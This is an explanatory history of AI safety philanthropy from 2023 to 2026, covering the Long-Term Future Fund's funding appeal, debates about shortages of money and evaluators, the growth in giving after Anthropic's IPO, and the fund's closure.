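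The most urgent period lasted only about two weeks, until Zhang's update of 13 September. Zhang had expected the LTFF's bar to return to about Open Philanthropy's level by October if fundraising went well. Donors who gave in those two weeks may well have saved good projects that could not wait. After that, giving in October rather than November probably made little difference, as long as the match was still open.

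### Whether the money could do harm

A LessWrong user called sapphire had a more basic objection. Sapphire would have sent the LTFF $300,000 to $400,000 that day but feared that AI safety was a front for making AI systems more capable. As evidence, sapphire noted that several people named in the appeal had ties to the AI developer Anthropic. Zhang reposted the objection on the Effective Altruism Forum so that other donors would see it.

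In an answer on LessWrong, Zhang could not promise that a donation would do more good than harm, and doubted that any attempt to improve the long-term future had much more than a 60% or 70% chance of doing so. Some of the fund's grantees went on to work at AI companies, and the fund had not kept good track of which past grants had turned out badly. Zhang believed the LTFF was more careful about advancing AI capabilities than most large longtermist funders. But a donor with good judgement who cared above all about avoiding that risk could probably do better by choosing projects directly.

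Zhang still thought making many grants was worthwhile, and compared them to tosses of a coin slightly weighted in one's favour. Suppose each of 100 grants has a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm. If the results are independent, the chance that the grants do more good than harm overall is about 97%. Zhang added that real grants are less reassuring, because one terrible grant could cancel the benefits of all the others, and grants based on the same beliefs about AI could all fail together.

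Chan argued that the risk from safety research itself was small. He said that when people from this community had advanced AI capabilities, they had nearly always been trying to. The main exception was early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and helped make chatbots commercially useful. He guessed that research aimed at a goal is about ten times as effective as research that contributes to it by accident.

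He also thought that the LTFF's shortage of money was probably leading more researchers to join Anthropic. Some people he knew were interviewing for its capabilities teams because they wanted a secure job close to safety work and could find few other jobs like that. Chan himself had turned down an offer from Anthropic. He was relying on conversations, so we can't tell how many people were in this position, but his point does answer sapphire directly, because withholding the donation could also speed up AI development.

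Zhang agreed only in part. When money was tight, the fund mostly supported people who were ready to do useful safety research. With more money, it would again pay promising beginners to learn, and Zhang expected more of those grants to end up helping AI capabilities. Sapphire's worry therefore applies more strongly to grants beyond the first million dollars. Habryka, who shared a version of the worry, thought it unlikely that AI safety was a front but plausible that AI companies and people in the effective altruism network had captured much of the field and were using it to build their own influence.

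The scoring system gave some protection against harmful projects, but one manager admitted to usually giving a low positive score to a grant that seemed slightly harmful, so that more confident colleagues could outvote them. If the threshold is 2.5 and a colleague scores the grant at 4.5, a 1 from the doubtful manager makes the average 2.75 and the grant passes, whereas a −1 would make it 1.75 and the grant would fail. Another manager did use negative scores in such cases but offered to change them if others felt strongly. Both habits make sense for someone who is unsure, but they make it easier to approve grants that one rater expects to do harm.

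Parikh and Zhang listed three drawbacks in the appeal that they did not expect to fix:

- The funds had less control over grantees than an organisation has over its staff, and so could not always stop them from spreading dangerous information or damaging the movement's reputation.
- Donors who pooled their money gave one group of grantmakers more power over what got funded. This sits awkwardly with the appeal's argument for more independent funders, although the two funds were much smaller than Open Philanthropy.
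- Small grants might keep talented people in a community of grant seekers when they could do more good in technology, policy or academia.

One commenter provided a little evidence on the last point by informally checking on about 18 people who had received early-career grants from the LTFF. The commenter found at least 14 doing work relevant to AI safety, effective altruism or global catastrophic risks. The check took about twenty minutes and did not cover what these people would have done without the grants, so it only shows that most of them stayed in the field.

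## Whether AI safety lacked money, evaluators or projects

When Parikh and Zhang published their appeal, people in AI safety were already arguing about whether the field lacked money. In July 2023 John Wentworth, a researcher whose work the LTFF supported, reported that grantmakers in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had started to run short of money within the last month or two. For several years before that, they had told him they could pay for every project they found promising and still have money left over. He had heard that Lightspeed Grants, a new funder with about $5 million to give, had far more promising applications than it could support, and that the LTFF was also short of money.

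Wentworth was not a grantmaker and was mostly repeating casual conversations. He did not know whether the shortage would last. If it did, he thought earning to give (taking a well-paid job to donate) might become a good option again. For the moment, grants to train or recruit newcomers made less sense, and applicants might do better by asking for less money.

Several readers had the same impression. One from the research non-profit FAR AI said the organisation could definitely use more money. They said it would still rather hire a strong researcher than have that person earn to give, but the choice was closer than it used to be. A sceptic pointed out that the LTFF's website showed $2 million in the bank. Zhang replied that the balance was about $1.8 million, but some of it was already promised to grantees. Lightspeed's roughly 600 applications are weaker evidence than they look, because we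 don't know how many of the rejected ones were good.

Another commenter had asked Open Philanthropy staff this question at a conference. The staff said they had too few qualified people to give money away fast enough.

### Small grants and large ones

Stephen McAleese, who had just published *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023), replied to Wentworth with figures on the two funders' 2022 AI safety grants.

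| AI safety grants in 2022 | Open Philanthropy | LTFF |
|---|---|---|
| Number of grants | 53 | 135 |
| Total | Over $70 million | About $5 million |
| Median grant | $239,000 | $19,000 |
| Average grant | About $1.3 million | $38,000 |

McAleese supposed that a large grant takes about as much administrative work as a small one. If so, evaluators spend far more time per dollar on small grants. At its approval rate of about 37%, the LTFF had to assess about 70 applications and approve about 26 to give away $1 million in grants of average size. Open Philanthropy could give away the same amount in one grant.

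McAleese concluded that money was scarcer for individuals and small projects than for organisations, and that a well-known organisation might even find it easier to get $1 million from Open Philanthropy than an unknown researcher would to get $10,000 from the LTFF. One commenter thought the real divide was between people the grantmakers knew and people they didn't, since a founder usually needs money before there is an organisation. McAleese agreed this was a better way to put it, but thought organisations were more likely to be well known.

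He suggested that the LTFF ask Open Philanthropy for more money. A few weeks later, the two organizations announced that Open Philanthropy's fixed grants would end. So the LTFF's shortage was partly due to how the field's largest funder chose to spend its money.

In September, Ajeya Cotra, a senior programme officer at Open Philanthropy, responded to the talk of tight funding by saying that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on AI safety, but that all three of its AI teams were understaffed. She was the only person there focused mainly on technical research. She had started making grants in November 2022 and had spent the first few months on applicants affected by FTX's collapse. She had chosen not to open a general call for proposals because she could not have kept up with the applications. She also applied a higher bar to new organisations than to career grants, because young and inexperienced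 founders often ran into complications.

Zhang was not sure that a lack of staff was really limiting Open Philanthropy. It did not seem to be trying very hard to hire, and some people there who could have evaluated AI grants had moved to other projects. It might also have been saving money until it had a better strategy. Another commenter noted that Open Philanthropy had raised its bar after FTX's collapse, as a funder short of money would. McAleese put its AI safety spending at about $46 million for 2023, well below the 2022 figure. Either a lack of staff or a lack of money could explain that fall, and Open Philanthropy's totals vary a lot from year to year anyway because it often makes large grants that cover several years.

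Later evidence mostly supports Cotra. Julian Hazell, who works there, reported that the technical safety team tripled its staff over about a year while its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. By his account, the good done per dollar stayed about the same. If good projects had been the main limit, the larger team should have had to fund worse ones. The funder is judging its own grants, and the field was also growing, but the whole increase would be hard to explain without a backlog of fundable work.

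Zhang named money and strategic vision as the LTFF's two biggest constraints, and said that staff time and good applications had become less of a problem. At about the same time, Zhang had also written that the fund had always been short of grantmaking capacity and that 2023 was worse. The two statements are hard to reconcile fully. New guest managers had recently joined, though, and they could assess applications but not set the fund's direction. That was a chair's job, and finding one was by then the fund's top priority.

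Most of these claims can be true together, because they concern different applicants. A student asking for $20,000 could apply to the LTFF, which had people to assess the application but might not have the money to fund it. A new research group asking for $1 million needed Open Philanthropy, which had the money but only one person to assess technical proposals. The LTFF was not much help to such a group. Zhang expected that even if its donations doubled, the LTFF would rather fund more independent researchers than most new organisations. Established groups with a record and a contact at Open Philanthropy were probably the best placed.

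The shortages also spread from one funder to another. The fund's six-month target was $5 million, but Zhang estimated that projects at that level could now use $6 million to $9 million, largely because people who could not get money elsewhere were applying.

Good projects were scarce in some places too. McAleese noted that SERI MATS accepted about 60 of roughly 460 applicants for its summer 2023 programme, although the programme cost less than $1 million. He inferred that it lacked experienced mentors. He also thought the field was somewhat short of money, talent and leadership.

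### A second fund and a defence of the first

A reader of Wentworth's post had asked why no fund was devoted to AI alignment alone, since many people worried about AI had never heard of longtermism. The LTFF's managers were already considering one, and on 27 December 2023 they quietly launched the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), in time for American donors to give before the tax year ended. According to ARM Fund's *Introducing the AI Risk Mitigation Fund* (2023), it would support technical research, policy work and the training of new people. The managers hoped to attract donors, such as people in technology, who cared about catastrophic risks from AI but not effective altruism and had no time to assess projects themselves.

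The new fund initially had roughly the same staff as the LTFF, so it could help with the shortage of money but not the shortage of evaluators.

In December 2024, Zhang argued that donors should keep the LTFF going because no other funder did everything it did. The LTFF supported technical researchers outside the AI companies at an early stage, helped people change careers, and funded odd or controversial projects. Open Philanthropy's grants were mostly too large for this. A new programme from Schmidt Futures excluded research on catastrophic risks, and applicants on the crowdfunding site Manifund could not be sure that anyone with money would look at their proposals. More than two-thirds of the researchers in a typical MATS cohort applied to the LTFF.

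Zhang also thought someone needed to fund safety researchers who did not depend on AI companies, because people hoping for a job at a company may hesitate to criticise it. The fund was far too small to balance the companies' influence, but Zhang thought having one such funder was much better than having none.

To do all this, the LTFF needed well over $1 million a year, enough to pay for about ten people at $100,000 each, some in training and some doing research. In 2023 Parikh and Zhang had wanted the fund to spend $1 million a month. Although that was a goal and the new figure was a minimum, the difference still shows that the managers had become much less ambitious.

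Zhang showed that the role was worth filling, but not that the LTFF filled it well, and said the argument was not a complete case for donating. A commenter asked whether the fund should leave career grants to Open Philanthropy and concentrate on what Open Philanthropy would not fund. Zhang had already conceded that MATS and the training organisation BlueDot Impact had taken over some of the work. But replacements often failed. In January 2022, people seriously discussed closing the LTFF and letting others replace it, and nearly three years later many of the proposed projects still did not exist.

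Specific funding gaps were easy to find in late 2024, when the post *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* listed several AI fellowship programmes that could use more money and a high-school outreach project that was $1 million short. It also noted that new donors had begun to make larger grants.

### More money, and where it did not reach

Giving grew very quickly after that. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, compiled in summer 2026, gives these estimates for some of the main funders. Coefficient Giving is Open Philanthropy's new name.

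| Funder | AI safety grants, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $20 million |

Many of the figures are guesses from public information, and some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. Even so, the total for these six would more than triple in a year. The bulletin put the LTFF at about $3 million.

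The number of evaluators had not kept up. In late November 2025, Coefficient Giving's technical safety team still had only three people investigating grants. Hazell estimated that between 30 and 60 people worldwide did serious evaluation of AI safety grants. The bulletin's figure of 70 AI safety staff at Coefficient Giving alone presumably includes people who do other work. Tyler John, who had worked there, said that proposals good enough to fund sometimes waited too long or were rejected because nobody had time to assess them properly.

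Much of the expected money would come from people at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which went public in November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, calculated that Anthropic's charitable commitments were worth about $144 billion at the closing price on 23 November. That figure includes a company fund holding 5% of the shares, the shares employees had pledged, and Anthropic's match of those pledges. It excludes the seven co-founders' legally non-binding promise to give away 80% of their shares.

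Charities had received little of this by then. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees could not sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety, because global health and animal charities are hoping for it too. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which give an immediate tax benefit but have no deadline for passing the money on. When the listing was still a rumour, one commenter recalled that people had quit their jobs counting on FTX's money, then faced a higher funding bar when it vanished. Anthropic is a very different company, but it is still risky to start an organisation that relies on donations tied to its share price.

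Political advocacy seems to have remained short of money while funding for research grew. The AI industry spent more than $100 million lobbying the US government in 2025, according to the 2026 post *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*, whose author was setting up a service to advise donors. The post compares this with the $310,000 spent by the largest AI safety group that can lobby freely. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the imbalance, because companies presumably lobby on many issues besides safety.

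American law explains part of the gap. Ordinary charities, or 501(c)(3) organisations, can do only limited lobbying. A 501(c)(4) organisation can do much more, but private foundations find it hard to fund one, so a large foundation with a growing budget may be unable to help. Individual donors face fewer restrictions. In *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, from October 2025, one contributor recommended giving to two such groups, although one of them probably had enough money for most of 2026. The same contributor thought some political donations would do about five times as much good as donations to the best of these groups, but gave no calculation.

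Canelakes reports that Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. This weakens the claim that nobody funds advocacy, but it does little for groups that want to restrain companies like Anthropic. One critic feared that money from Anthropic's staff would go overwhelmingly to technical research and leave out campaigns to stop companies from developing more powerful systems.

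### The end of the LTFF

Parikh announced the closing of the LTFF on 11 August 2026 (EA Forum, *Transformative AI Fund*, 2026). He explained the decision in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. The managers had decided to step back, and they thought donors had trusted them personally, so they closed the fund instead of handing its name to a new team. Other grantmakers now ran large programmes for technical research, policy and career changes. The managers also had other work that seemed more valuable to them, such as Habryka's new funding platform, Lightcone Commons.

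Legal difficulties were another reason. EA Funds had by then returned to the Centre for Effective Altruism. The Centre could easily make most LTFF grants, but many of Parikh's favourites funded individuals, for-profit companies or work close to politics. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal or reputational risks for the Centre. Parikh noticed he had begun to limit what he would consider. He thought the Centre's caution was reasonable but did not want to work under it.

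Parikh also disagreed with the common view that the field mainly needed more evaluators. He thought that spending billions well was limited more by people's ability to notice important ideas that others had overlooked and act on them quickly. Full-time grantmakers rarely develop the deep knowledge needed to back an unpopular idea, so the LTFF had relied on part-timers.

Parikh's view fits Hazell's evidence better than it first appears. Hazell showed that more evaluators could give away $140 million without an obvious loss of quality, but Parikh was talking about sums many times larger, for which there may not be enough good proposals. He also accepted that small grants benefit greatly from dedicated staff, much as Bergal had argued when she suggested a full-time chair in 2023. Parikh's view about billions rests on experience and is hard to test.

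On the same day, EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund with a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, who was hiring a colleague. Lundin thought organisations were the scarce resource. Individuals had many courses and fellowships, but few funders would give a founder the first $25,000 to try something out. The fund would typically give $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, and would accept applications at any time. It would support work on biological or nuclear risks only where they involved AI, so some of the LTFF's old applicants would have to look elsewhere. Lundin also said the fund could use several times its starting money of about $1 million, which suggests that small early grants could still be short of money even though the field expected billions.

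The LTFF had about $3.7 million left. A quarter of this, about $0.9 million, went towards starting the new fund. The old managers kept control of the other $2.8 million, for existing applicants and the first round of Lightcone Commons. In *Lightcone Commons* (2026), Habryka put the LTFF's contribution to that round at about $2 million, out of an expected $15 million to $25 million from all funders.

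On the platform, each evaluator ranks projects and says how much each should get before money goes to the next one. Funders can rank projects themselves or rank the evaluators they trust. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one has $2 million and the other $6 million, and both would give a project up to $100,000, they pay $25,000 and $75,000. This makes it easier for several funders to share the work of a few good evaluators. Lightcone waived its usual 5% in fees on the LTFF's money because Habryka was on both sides of the arrangement. A reader replied that the more serious conflict of interest was in choosing who would get the grants, since many applicants were likely to be friends or former colleagues of the people deciding.

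The closing also left a gap for ordinary donors. Giving What We Can, which helps people choose effective charities, had relied on the LTFF and a Longview fund for its recommendations on catastrophic risks, and both were closing. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, the organization approached eight possible replacements and found only one ready for evaluation, a fund for nuclear weapons policy. It planned to assess others, including the Transformative AI Fund, in early 2027.

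In 2023 Zhang warned that the LTFF might have to shrink or close if it could count on only $100,000 a month. The fund did shrink, to spending about $250,000 a month if the bulletin's estimate is right, but when it closed it had enough money left for more than another year at that rate. Low donations may have contributed indirectly to the closure by making it harder to recruit a new chair. Parikh, the interim chair after Bergal, was still leading the fund when it closed. But he did not mention a lack of money among his reasons for closing it, and a larger budget would not have removed the legal friction.
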